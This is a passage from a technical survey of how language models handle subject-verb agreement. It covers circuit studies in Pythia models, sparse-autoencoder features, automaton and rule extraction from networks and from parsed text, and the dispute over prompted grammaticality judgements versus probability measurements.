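Most of the shrinking happened by step 18,000, and the number of neurons later rose again. The copies of pythia-410m mostly followed the same pattern. They needed between 345 and 766 neurons at step 2,000, and nine of the ten needed between 6 and 58 at the end. The tenth, which needed 255, had lost much of its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects late in training and relearned it with too little time left to shrink the circuit again.

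The leading head in pythia-1b changed during training, but the neurons largely stayed the same. The final set still contained 18 of the 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000. Early in training, the important neurons mostly fed into the head in layer 15 or took their input from it, and over time most switched to the head in layer 13. The leading head also changed in six of the ten copies of pythia-410m, in no consistent direction. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that the early, diffuse circuit arises from whatever features happen to be useful and then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one.

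An extracted rule is more likely to hold for more than one network if it states what the components do and leaves out where they are. "Head 7 of layer 15 carries the number" described pythia-1b well at step 5,000 but poorly by the end of training, even though the model was choosing nearly the same verbs. According to Yao and colleagues, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges and colleagues, 2024) traced Pythia models on four tasks, including agreement, and found that the algorithm stayed the same while its components changed.

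### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues assembled a much smaller circuit by hand for the fully trained pythia-1b. They started with the leading head and 21 neurons that relevance patching or another method had identified, then removed three neurons that made almost no difference. This left ten neurons at the subject and eight at the last word before the verb.

The ten neurons at the subject are plural detectors. The researchers tested them on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and 144 words that are not nouns. The strongest detector had an average activation of 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on the other words, so it responded to singular nouns much as it did to words with no number. The other nine showed the same pattern.

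The head then carries the subject's grammatical number to the last word. It outputs 256 values, but nearly all of its effect on agreement lies along one direction. Swapping only the position along this direction gave a sufficiency of 71%, compared with 68% for swapping the whole output, and swapping everything except this direction had almost no effect. The head therefore signals the verb form to later layers with a single value per sentence.

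Three of the eight neurons at the last word promote the correct verb. One is active after plural subjects and promotes "are", "were" and "have", while the other two are active after singular subjects and promote the singular forms. The remaining five neurons weaken the preference for the correct verb, and averaging out their activity widened the gap by about 25%. They may stop the preference from becoming too strong, but the study doesn't establish why they are there.

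The head accounts for most of these scores. Alone, it reaches 67% necessity and 68% sufficiency, and adding the 18 neurons raises these to 78% and 83%. Using every MLP neuron in the same layers and positions instead, about 6,000 times as many, raises them only to 83% and 88%. When the researchers left the circuit unchanged and gave all those other neurons activations from sentences with the opposite grammatical number, the gap stayed at 3.54, so the circuit accounts for nearly all the number information within these layers.

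Some of the mechanism lies outside the ten detectors. A second head carries some of the number information, and so do neurons at the preposition. The researchers also excluded the first layer's MLP, because averaging out its activity damaged the model's predictions in general. They suspect that this layer constructs the number feature, which would mean that the detectors mainly amplify an existing signal. They acknowledge that they made several judgement calls in identifying the circuit and that it may not be the smallest or the best.

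### Other constructions and real text

The researchers found the circuit using sentences with a prepositional phrase, then tested it on others without changing it.

| Opening | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

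The same components therefore handle relative clauses about as well as prepositional phrases, which is good evidence against a separate mechanism for each of these four constructions. The circuit also worked with 13 subject nouns (82% sufficiency) and 36 verbs (85%) that weren't used to find it, so it isn't specific to the nouns "guard" and "doctor" or the verb "be".

The last row covers 80 sentence openings from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Half had singular subjects and half plural, and the researchers wrote a counterpart with the opposite grammatical number for each. The circuit's scores barely dropped on this set, even though some openings are long, such as "The number of pilots licensed by the CAA to fly powered aircraft in 2005". However, all 80 begin with "The" and then the subject noun, so they vary more than the templates in vocabulary and length but hardly more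 in the subject's position.

The circuit clearly failed when an adverb came before the verb. In "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell to 42%, and after the swap the model still preferred the verb that matched the original subject. The full model handled these sentences well, with a slightly larger gap than usual, so it must have used components outside the circuit. The researchers suggest that the eight neurons at the last word may work only when that word ends a noun phrase, a distinction the textbook rule doesn't make. The model would then have to use other neurons to choose a verb after "often".

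### Plural features in Pythia-70m

Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for the same path in Pythia-70m, using features instead of neurons. They first needed a measure of how strongly the model prefers singular verbs in general. A single pair such as "is" and "are" won't do, because a feature that changes its probabilities might have more to do with forms like "is running" than with number. They collected 367 verb pairs in which both forms are single tokens, and left out words that are often nouns, such as "houses". For each pair they computed

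*r* = ln [P(singular form) / P(plural form)]

and added up the results with a weight for each pair:

weight = −1 / ln [P(singular form) + P(plural form)]

A pair with a combined probability of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.33, and one with 0.0001 gets 0.11. Unlikely verbs count for less because the model's choices among them are noisy. For example, after "The dogs that the cat sees", the model gave "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and "shoot" 0.00005. Two further factors reduce the score if an intervention changes how probable the verb is overall, or how probable verbs are compared with other words. An intervention that merely changes the topic therefore gets a low score.

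To test a feature, the researchers set it to its value in the matching sentence with the opposite grammatical number. The feature's strength is the fraction of the difference between the two sentences that this change removes, so it has the same form as sufficiency. They repeated the test for openings like "The man in the park" and for two positions in sentences with a relative clause, and added 200 pairs of longer sentences.

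Several features in the model mark plural nouns, and each responds most strongly to nouns with a certain kind of meaning. One is strongest on people and groups, such as "children", "women" and "companies", another on objects such as "lamps" and "locks", and a third on words to do with art, learning and religion. These features feed into the same later features, which promote or suppress plural verbs whatever the noun means. The separate features are therefore weak evidence that the model has many small habits instead of one category of number. Solinsky and Pakhomov also suspect that their autoencoders sometimes split a single feature into several.

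The subject's number reaches the last word by two routes. One goes directly from the subject. The other passes through the word after the subject, such as "that" in "The dogs that the woman sees", and activates a plural-verb feature that the model uses only when other words separate the subject from its verb. GPT-2 also had a mechanism that depended on whether the subject and verb were adjacent. Pythia-1b seems to have a similar route through an intermediate word. By the end of training, its main head took about half as much number information from the preposition as from the subject, whereas the early heads took almost none from the preposition.

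The second route explains one kind of mistake. After a plural subject, the model copies the feature for separated subjects onto every word of the relative clause. This helps it choose the main verb after the clause but interferes with its choice of verb inside the clause. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should be singular, but the plural feature from "lawyers" is present at "minister". When the researchers removed that feature at "minister", the model's preference for singular verbs increased. The opposite case, "The lawyer that the ministers", causes less trouble, which fits their finding that this route is better at promoting plural verbs than singular ones.

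### Whether the singular is a default

Solinsky and Pakhomov found features for plural nouns but none for singular nouns in three of their four sets of sentences, all except the set with the longest sentences. Partly for this reason, they infer that the singular is the default. This fits well with the verb end of the path, where a feature promotes singular verbs unless a plural subject suppresses it. This suppression influenced the verb more than the features that promote plural forms directly.

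Yao and colleagues found the same asymmetry in the plural detectors of pythia-1b, which they measured without an autoencoder. This makes it less likely that the asymmetry is a product of the autoencoder. An autoencoder could produce it because it describes activations as additions to a constant, and if that constant is close to the activation for a typical singular noun, only plurals will need a feature. Linguists have also long described the singular as the unmarked number in human languages. Solinsky and Pakhomov think the asymmetry probably comes from the text that people and models learn from.

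The singular default applies to nouns but not to the whole circuit. On the word after the subject, Pythia-70m has a feature that is high for singular subjects and suppresses plural verbs. Pythia-1b has neurons at the last word that activate after singular subjects. These components may implement the default, since something has to promote "is" without a plural mark.

In the two larger models, Solinsky and Pakhomov checked only features of the words themselves, before any attention takes place. The table gives the strength of each model's main plural feature for sentences like "The man in the park".

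| Model | Removing it from a plural subject | Adding it to a singular subject |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Nearly all the number features in the larger models also marked the plural, so this pattern carries over from a model with 70 million parameters to one with eight billion. The one exception was a singular feature in Llama, which mattered only for verbs inside a relative clause. The larger models had fewer number features that affected the verb, and one feature dominated in each model.

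Removing the plural mark had more effect than adding it in Pythia and Gemma, but less in Llama. Singular could be the default without this difference, because if one mark determined the verb's number, adding it should work as well as removing it. Pythia might need several plural marks to overcome its bias toward singular verbs, so that removing one does more than adding one. But Gemma, like Llama, relies mainly on a single feature, and it still shows the asymmetry. The scarcity of singular noun features is better evidence that singular is the default.

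### Features or neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular for tracing circuits because researchers expected individual neurons to be too hard to interpret. According to Yao and colleagues, Marks and colleagues used them in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025) to find circuits for subject-verb agreement with fewer than 250 components in Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b. Their test sentences have since become a standard benchmark.

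Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ran this benchmark on Llama-3.1-8B and found that circuits of neurons can be just as small. They kept only the activations in the circuit and set everything else of the same type to its average. Faithfulness is the share of the agreement gap that survives:

faithfulness = (*G* with only the circuit − *G* with nothing) / (*G* of the full model − *G* with nothing)

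"With nothing" means that every component of that type is at its average. The researchers also tried the reverse, averaging out the circuit and keeping the rest, which should leave almost no gap if the circuit is complete. Averaged over four constructions, about 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both tests. Their test of faithfulness is closer to the everyday meaning of "sufficient" than Yao and colleagues' measure, because the circuit has to work without help from other neurons. This is one reason not to compare the 200 neurons directly with the 18 in pythia-1b.

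Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because of where researchers measured the MLP. Arora and colleagues took the neurons' activations before the layer mixes them into its output, and needed about 100 times fewer components than with the mixed output. Ranking components with relevance patching instead of an older method closed the rest of the gap with autoencoders. Neurons have the advantage of being part of the model, whereas an autoencoder only approximates the activations and leaves an error that nobody can interpret. However, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit of neurons still has too many parts for a person to interpret easily.

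Parts of the circuit may also work in more than one language. Yao and colleagues report that Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found a head in Gemma 2B that carries the subject's number in both English and Spanish. In Pythia-70m, the main feature that promotes plural verbs also raises the probability of "sont", "são" and "hanno", which are plural verb forms in French, Portuguese and Italian. If the same components determine verb forms in several languages, they probably carry something closer to "plural" in general than to a list of English verb forms without -s.

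### The circuit as a written rule

The findings from the two Pythia models fit together well enough to write down as a procedure:

1. If a noun is plural, put a plural mark on it. If it is singular, do nothing.
2. At the last word before the verb, collect the mark from the subject, partly by way of the word that follows the subject.
3. If a plural mark has arrived, favour plural verb forms and hold back singular ones. Otherwise, favour singular forms.

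For "The keys to the cabinet", the procedure puts a mark on "keys", carries it to "cabinet" and favours "are". For "The key to the cabinet", no mark reaches "cabinet", so the procedure defaults to "is". The textbook rule gives the same two answers. The whole procedure has not been confirmed in any single model, because its first and third steps come from separate studies that used different methods.

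Unlike the textbook rule, the procedure defaults to the singular and allows for degrees. A weak plural mark from the wrong noun can add to the total at the last word, which makes a mistake more likely but not certain. For Pythia-70m, one could also add an exception, like Rule B, to cover a singular verb inside a relative clause when the main subject is plural.

Compound subjects would be a good test of the procedure. "The key and the lock" takes "are" even though neither noun is plural. The first step marks neither noun, so the procedure predicts "is". Neither study's templates include compound subjects. If a model reliably chose "are", it would have to add a plural mark at "and" or later, and the procedure would need another step.

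### How the model finds the subject

The hardest part of the textbook rule is identifying the subject, which the second step covers only with the phrase "from the subject". The plural detectors in pythia-1b respond to plural nouns generally, so they are probably active at both "keys" and "cabinets". The attention head has to take the plural mark from "keys" and largely ignore "cabinets". In a transformer, that selection depends on the query and key vectors.

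Solinsky and Pakhomov expected a matching pair of features, one on the subject's key and one on the query at the last word, to raise the attention weight together. They examined the head that carries 56% of the link between a plural-noun feature and a plural-verb feature, and removed each of the query's 1,024 features in turn. About 11.0% of these removals cut the link by more than half, but so did 11.6% of removals along random directions. Because the autoencoder's features did no better than chance, the researchers gave up this line of analysis. The result is stronger evidence about the autoencoder than about the model, which might still identify subjects in a way that this autoencoder could not separate.

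The other experiments reveal little about how the head excludes the second noun. Yao and colleagues' sentence pairs differ only in the subject's number, so their scores mainly show how that number passes through the model. In nearly all their sentences the subject is also the first noun, so the model could be using a much simpler rule based on position. One set of sentences does rule out the simplest such rule, that the verb agrees with the first noun. In "At the office, the guard near the doctors", the first noun is "office", yet changing "guard" to "guards" still reversed the model's preference, and the circuit's sufficiency was 85%.

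The templates don't rule out a slightly better shortcut, "Use the first noun that doesn't belong to a prepositional phrase", because it picks out the subject in all of them, including those with relative clauses. But in a sentence that starts with "The cabinet's keys", it wrongly chooses "cabinet". If the head in pythia-1b took its plural mark from "keys" in that sentence, that would rule out this shortcut too, but we would still need to examine the head's attention queries and keys to find out what the model uses instead.

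## Written rules computed from networks and from text

The three-step procedure for the Pythia models is readable because researchers interpreted each component and wrote the steps themselves. Other methods compute written rules, either from a trained network to describe what it does, or from a collection of sentences to describe the language. Networks may not follow the rules computed from sentences.

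### Querying a network until an automaton matches it

A finite automaton is one of the simplest machines that can process strings of any length. It has a fixed set of states and starts in one of them. Each symbol it reads moves it to a next state determined only by the current state and that symbol. Each state is labeled yes or no, and the label of the state where the automaton stops is its answer. If an automaton has only a few states, a person can draw all of it and follow it by hand.

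*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses a trained recurrent network as the teacher in L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* infers an unknown automaton from the teacher's answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the unknown automaton accepts a particular string. An equivalence query checks whether a complete proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher must return a counterexample, which is a string that the proposed automaton misclassifies.

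Take a toy network that reads four symbols: "key", "keys", a phrase with a singular noun (such as "to the cabinet") and a phrase with a plural noun (such as "to the cabinets"). "Yes" means that it gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Suppose it always goes by the last "key" or "keys" it has read, and prefers "is" if it has read neither. L* first queries the empty string and gets "is". It then queries each symbol alone. Since "keys" gets "are", one state is not enough, so L* adds a second and queries "keys" followed by each of the four symbols. After nine queries it has this automaton:

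| Current state | key | keys | singular phrase | plural phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular (start), answer "is" | singular | plural | singular | singular |
| plural, answer "are" | singular | plural | plural | plural |

"The keys to the cabinet" moves the automaton to the plural state at "keys" and leaves it there, so the answer is "are".

Now suppose another network makes attraction errors. After "keys" and two singular phrases, as in "The keys to the cabinet by the door", it switches to "is" and from then on behaves as if the subject were singular. None of the nine queries has more than two symbols, so L* proposes the same automaton as before. This time the equivalence query returns "keys" with two singular phrases as a counterexample. L* then splits the plural state, because "keys" alone and "keys" with one singular phrase both lead to "are", but adding another singular phrase changes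 the verb to "is" only in the second case. Like Rule B, the resulting three-state automaton describes the network correctly but not English.

Equivalence queries are hard to answer for a real network because nobody can check every string. Weiss and colleagues approximated them with a second automaton, which they built by dividing the space of possible activations into regions and treating each region as a state. They started with a single region. When the two automata classified a string differently, the researchers ran the network on it. If L*'s automaton was wrong, the string was a counterexample; otherwise, they split a region. Every counterexample is therefore a string that L*'s automaton and the network classify differently, and some actual input justifies each state of the final automaton. However, the two automata can match each other while both differ from the network.

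The method worked very well on small artificial languages. The researchers generated nine random ten-state automata over three letters and trained a network on each. Eight of the nine extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and the ninth had 155. On random strings of up to 1,000 letters, the extracted automata agreed with their networks at least 99.8% of the time on average.

The method was less successful with a network that had learned to recognise simple email addresses. The network made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the method found that it wrongly accepted "25.net". After about three minutes, L* produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random. The counterexamples proved that the network hadn't learned the intended pattern, but the method couldn't produce a readable description of what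 the network had learned instead.

### Why sentences and transformers strain the method

The toy network's symbols already separate the subject from the nouns in the phrases after it, which is the hardest part of agreement. If the only symbols were "singular noun" and "plural noun", a two-state automaton that updated its state to match each noun would implement the nearest-noun rule.

Nested clauses make things worse. After "The keys that the guard that the thieves", three verbs are still to come, as in "fear holds are", and they must be plural, singular and plural in that order. An automaton has no memory except its current state, so it needs a different state for every combination of pending subjects:

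states needed for *d* pending subjects = 2^*d*

That makes 8 states for three subjects and 1,024 for ten. Weiss and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with balanced parentheses, where L* learned one more level of nesting from each counterexample and reached a depth of eight within the time limit. Parentheses need one more state per level, because the automaton only has to count them. Since people rarely nest clauses more than two or three deep, an automaton with limited depth might still cover most real English.

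Vocabulary size is a more practical obstacle. L* makes at least one query for each symbol in each state, which is manageable for the 38 characters of the email language but requires a lot of computation for a model with tens of thousands of tokens. L* also cannot tolerate noise. BERT's tendency to prefer common verb forms would force L* to add states for particular verbs, and the automaton would soon be too large to read.

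Transformers raise a further difficulty because they process all the words of a text together and don't carry a single state from one word to the next. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, addressed this by training a recurrent network to imitate BERT's answers and its final activations for the whole string. They then extracted an automaton from the recurrent network. Four of their 16 languages show how the results varied.

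| Language | BERT correct | Imitation matches BERT | Automaton matches BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings without "000" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 3, a standard test language | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| Parity (whether a count is odd or even) | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |

The last column gives fidelity, which can be high even when accuracy is low. On parity, BERT performed at about chance, yet the automaton matched 99.6% of its answers. This is odd because the automaton was extracted from an imitation that matched BERT only half the time. BERT may have given the same answer to nearly every string, which a trivial automaton could copy by luck. Either way, the 99.6% is poor evidence that the method recovered anything BERT had computed.

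Where BERT had trouble learning a language, the automata had around 30 states, though the language itself typically needs fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers memorise particular sequences. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) objects that the automaton is aligned with the recurrent network that imitates the transformer, not with the transformer itself. The extra states might therefore come from the imitation instead of the transformer. The paper argues that to recognise such a language, a transformer must simulate a state of its own, which makes the recurrent network redundant. It extracts Moore machines instead, which are automata that give an output at every state. A Moore machine for agreement could output "is" or "are" after each word.

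### Rules for what an attention head responds to

In pythia-1b, one attention head carries most of the number information to the verb, but how it selects the subject remains unclear. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, propose a way to write such selections out as rules. They worked on the small version of GPT-2 and trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head. For a given output feature *u*, they computed two scores from the model's parameters:

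value score(*k*) = *d*ₖᵀ *W*ᵥᵀ *u*

attention score(*q*, *k*) = *d*_qᵀ *W*_Qᵀ *W*_K *d*ₖ

Here *k* is a feature of an earlier word, *q* is a feature of the current word, each *d* is the direction of a feature, and the *W*s are the head's parameters. The value score measures how much *k* raises the output feature *u* if the head attends to the earlier word. The attention score measures how strongly *q* draws the head's attention to *k*. If both scores are positive, the researchers write a skip-gram rule: *k* … *q* → *u*. For example, one feature in the first layer fits the rule "If … then" because it is active on "then" when "If" occurred earlier.

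With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million possible pairs. For each output feature, the researchers kept the 100 earlier-word features with the highest value scores and the 100 best current-word features for each of those. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by multiplying the two scores or by estimating each pair's effect on the output feature over a sample of text. The finished description is a list of pairs that predicts the output feature is active whenever at least one pair matches.

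precision = (cases where the list correctly predicts activity) / (cases where it predicts activity)

recall = (cases where the list correctly predicts activity) / (cases where the feature is active)

Suppose a feature is active in 50 texts and inactive in another 50. A single pair that matches 20 of the active texts and none of the inactive ones has 100% precision and 40% recall. If a list of ten pairs matches 40 active texts and 5 inactive ones, precision falls to 89% and recall rises to 80%. Adding a pair can never reduce recall, because a text counts as a match if any pair on the list matches it, but each added pair may introduce false positives.

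Friedman and colleagues report that about 100 pairs were enough to describe most features well, and that the descriptions improved as they added pairs. Ranking by estimated effect reached higher recall with fewer pairs than ranking by scores, but its precision was lower. Features in later layers needed more pairs, and their descriptions still fitted less well. The precision figures are also inflated, as the researchers recognise, because the inactive texts were random and few would have come close to matching a rule. Agreement tests without attractors have the same weakness.

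A list of matching pairs also leaves out words that turn a feature off. One feature is active on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" also appears. The attention score is 0.097 for "twitter" and 0.079 for "://". Since a head's attention weights must add up to one, "twitter" takes attention away from "://", and its value score is slightly negative (−0.007, against 0.119 for "://"). The researchers call this an absence rule. To test such rules in the first layer, they inserted the distracting word at the start of texts that matched a skip-gram rule, and the feature's average activation fell further with each copy added. The paper's estimates of how many features have a potential distractor range from over a quarter to a majority. A few features also seem to depend on how often a word appears, such as one that is more active when "games" has appeared several times.

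The paper's examples concern things like web addresses and cars, but a rule for agreement could be "plural noun … noun → plural subject". It would match "The keys to the cabinet" at "cabinet", but it would also wrongly match "The key to the cabinets by the door" at "door", because "cabinets" is an earlier plural noun. An absence rule might describe attraction, with a singular noun drawing attention away from "keys". To pick out the right noun, the rule would need an input feature that already means "head of the subject", and someone would then have to explain how the model computes that feature.

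### Labels that one model writes for another

Rules built from features are readable only if the features have descriptions. In the first layer, researchers can often list the words that activate a feature. For later layers they commonly use another language model. They collect passages in which the feature is most active, mark its activation on each token, and have the model write a short label. To score the label, they have a model predict the feature's activations from the label alone and compare these predictions with the real ones. Friedman and colleagues cite work by Bills and colleagues (2023) that reports the rank correlation between the two:

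score = 1 − 6 Σ (difference in rank)² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Suppose a feature is most active on "plural", followed by "noun", "form", "of" and "is", while the order predicted from the label is "noun", "plural", "form", "is", "of". Four of the five words are one place off, so the score is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8.

A label can score high and still be misleading. If most of the test passages are ones where the feature is most active, we learn little from the score about what weaker activations mean. Absence rules are also hard to find this way, because the examples won't include passages where "twitter" has switched the feature off. Skip-gram rules avoid some of these problems because they come from the parameters, but a list of a hundred pairs is far longer than a label.

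Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, shows two labels, written by different models, for a feature from the middle layers of GPT-2 small. GPT-3.5 Turbo describes the feature as words related to grammatical terms such as nouns, adjectives and verbs. GPT-4o mini describes it more narrowly as linguistic terms for grammatical number, specifically plural and singular forms. Someone searching for the mechanism of agreement might well choose this feature because of the second label.

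However, the feature seems to help GPT-2 talk about plurals rather than use them. The three tokens it promotes most are "pronouns", "noun" and "pronoun", and neither "is" nor "are" appears in the top ten. It is active on 0.067% of tokens, or about one in 1,500. A feature that helped choose verbs should be active much more often, because plural subjects are common. This one would presumably help GPT-2 continue a passage from a grammar book, where the next word might be "noun". This evidence isn't conclusive, since a feature can also influence the output through later layers. The direct test would be to remove the feature and see whether GPT-2 still predicts "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Removing the plural features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia-70m did change the verb.

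### Agreement rules from parsed text

A program can look for a language's grammatical rules in ordinary sentences, without using a language model's internals. *Automatic Extraction of Rules Governing Morphological Agreement* (Chaudhary, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) starts with text that people or a parser have annotated with parts of speech, grammatical features and links between words. In "The keys to the cabinet are", one link joins "keys" to "are" as its subject, and both words are plural, so the pair agrees in number. The program collects all such pairs and trains a decision tree to predict agreement from the two parts of speech and the type of link.

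Many pairs agree by accident. A singular verb often has a singular object, though no rule of English requires it. If 90% of the words marked for number are singular, two unrelated words will match with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. For each group of pairs in the tree, the program therefore compares the observed number of matches with the number expected by chance:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

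It labels agreement "required" if the difference is statistically significant and the effect size, χ² divided by the number of pairs, is over 0.5. Here are two invented groups of 100 pairs.

| Singular words in the text | Matches expected by chance | Matches observed | Effect size | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52 | 98 | 0.85 | required |
| 90% | 82 | 100 | 0.22 | chance |

Agreement in the second group is perfect, but the program still labels it as chance because there are so few plurals. Taking the square root, as statisticians usually do for this measure, would raise 0.22 only to 0.47. Something similar happened in Catalan, where 92% of words marked for person were third person. The program labelled all person agreement as accidental, although Catalan requires it.

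To check whether the rules were correct, linguists judged the most frequent combinations of word types and links for six grammatical features in three languages. The program's labels matched theirs in 89% of cases for Greek, 78% for Russian and 66% for Catalan, an average of 78%. This evaluation did not involve a language model.

The rules also cover only pairs of words. In "John and Mary love their dog", neither name is plural, so a pairwise rule has no plural noun to match with "love". The procedure from the Pythia circuits had the same problem with "The key and the lock". Parts of speech are also too coarse, since they don't separate mass nouns such as "rice" from nouns with ordinary plurals.

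*AUTOLEX* (Chaudhary, Sheikh and colleagues, 2022) let the tree use particular words and groups of words with similar meanings, and extended the method to word order and case in 61 languages. It produced 29 rules for English and 161 for Greek. One expert for each language judged 80% of the rules valid, but 40% of the valid ones were too specific or too general, so about half of all the rules were both valid and suitably precise. Seven of the English rules were new to the expert, including one that an adjective can follow words like "something", as in "something strange".

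The quality of the rules depends heavily on the parser. For Hmong Daw, a language of about a million speakers, the researchers had only a parser trained on other languages, and a linguist found just 5 of 30 word-order rules precise. *Teacher Perception of Automatically Extracted Grammar Concepts for L2 Language Learning* (Chaudhary, Sampath and colleagues, 2023) reports similar difficulty with Kannada and Marathi, two Indian languages with few parsing resources. On an automatic check, agreement rules scored 48% for Kannada and 61% for Marathi.

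### Scoring generated text against the rules

Rules taken from text can still be used to examine a model's output. Pratapa, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Morphosyntactic Well-formedness of Generated Texts*, extracted rules for agreement, case and verb forms in a similar way, then parsed new text and counted how often it satisfied them:

score = (rule applications satisfied) / (rule applications)

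A German sentence that violates two of the seven rules that apply to it scores 5/7, or 0.71, and the violations show which words are at fault. String probability doesn't show this, though in this study it was better than this score at picking the grammatical version of a sentence.

The method was unreliable at detecting individual errors. In essays by learners of Russian, only 18.5% of the passages it flagged were real errors, and it found 25.7% of the errors that annotators had marked. For German, after the researchers corrected some rules by hand, the figures were 40.0% and 34.1%. Many false alarms occurred because the parser misanalyzed typos and rarer word orders.

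Scores for whole translation systems were more informative, probably because many of the parser's mistakes average out over thousands of sentences. Among systems that translated from English in a 2018 competition, the score for agreement rules correlated with human ratings at 0.96 for Finnish, 0.91 for Czech and 0.71 for Russian, but only 0.07 for German.

A system can obey a rule without using it, so the extracted rules remain candidates to test against a model. A researcher could turn "subjects and verbs agree in number" into minimal pairs, including some with attractors, and measure the rule's fidelity. A researcher could also extract rules from text the model generated. Those rules would describe the model's own usage, to the extent that the parser was accurate.

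### Fidelity, length and coverage

The methods differ in how well their rules match a network, how long those rules are, and how much behaviour they cover.

| Method | What it describes | Length | Fidelity to a network | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automata | a whole network | about 10 states at best, over 100 at worst | above 99% at best, near chance at worst | small artificial languages |
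| Skip-gram and absence rules | one feature of one head | around 100 pairs | good for most features, lower in later layers | any text, but a tiny part of the model |
| Machine-written labels | one feature | a phrase | varies by feature | mostly strong activations |
| Decision trees over parsed text | the language | 29 rules for English in AutoLEX | unknown until someone tests it | agreement, case and word order |

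It is difficult to do well on all three, because exceptions make a rule longer. One way to express this is to give each rule a cost, where λ is the loss of fidelity that a reader would accept to save one clause:

cost = (1 − fidelity) + λ × (number of clauses)

Rule A, the textbook rule, had one clause and a fidelity of 92%. Rule B added an exception as a second clause and reached 98%. Each rule's score is one minus its fidelity, plus λ for each clause, and lower is better. Rule A scores 0.08 + λ and Rule B scores 0.02 + 2λ, so Rule B is better if λ is below 0.06.

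Widening a rule's coverage makes it harder to keep the rule both short and faithful to the model. The two-state automaton matched the first toy network perfectly, but with nested clauses the number of states doubles for each pending subject, so a rule that stays short loses fidelity on the new sentences. A table that lists the model's choice for every tested opening has perfect fidelity on those openings but is useless for any other.

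Some networks may have no short rule that covers everything they do. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Friedman and colleagues gave each one 2,048 features. At 100 pairs per feature, a complete description of the heads would take about 29 million pairs, roughly a quarter of the number of parameters in the model (124 million), and would still leave out the MLP neurons.

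## Grammaticality judgements compared with the model's own probabilities

Linguists often study what a speaker's grammar allows by asking whether a sentence sounds right, which the speaker can answer without stating a rule. Researchers can do the same with a language model by using a metalinguistic prompt, a question about language such as "Is this sentence grammatical?"

Researchers can also check a model's grammaticality judgements against its own probabilities. They compare the probabilities of "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is", and ask the model in a separate prompt which sentence is better. If the probabilities favour "is" but the model answers "are", its answer is correct for English but doesn't match what the model would write. Judgements, like extracted rules, can therefore have high correctness and low fidelity. If their fidelity were high,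 researchers could map a model's grammar by asking it thousands of questions, even when its owner doesn't release its probabilities.

### The dispute over prompts

In 2023, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three OpenAI models for grammaticality judgements and compared the answers with people's. As they summarise in *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2024), people noticed errors even in sentences that were hard to follow, whereas the models gave inaccurate and inconsistent answers, especially about ungrammatical sentences. The models also tended to say "yes" whatever the sentence.

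The 2024 study tested whether larger models do better. It used 40 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked each model about each sentence ten times. One of the ungrammatical sentences began "The paranoid foreman who supervised the coal miners presumably saved themselves". This resembles an attraction error, since "themselves" matches the nearby "miners" instead of "foreman". ChatGPT-4 was right 80% of the time, compared with 76% for 80 people, but its lead came entirely from the grammatical sentences. It accepted 93.5% of those, which implies that it rejected only about two thirds of the ungrammatical ones. ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard did no better than chance on ungrammatical sentences. ChatGPT-4 also changed its answer when the same sentence was repeated 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.6% for people. The original test sentences were already online when the researchers tested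 ChatGPT-4, so its training data may have included them.

Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy (2023) argued against this way of testing in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. To answer a metalinguistic prompt, a model has to understand the question and the required form of answer as well as the grammar. We can assume adults have those abilities, but we can't assume models do, so a wrong answer may be weak evidence about a model's grammar. Hu, Levy, Kyle Mahowald and others replied to Dentella and her co-authors in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), which used probabilities instead. Weaker models generally did much better when tested this way than when prompted.

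That same year, Leivada, Günther and Dentella replied that using different standards for people and models overestimates the models. Dentella and colleagues add that researchers have to interpret a probability as a fact about grammar, while a judgement is an actual use of language. Linguists have used judgement tasks with people for decades, so giving models the same task makes the results comparable.

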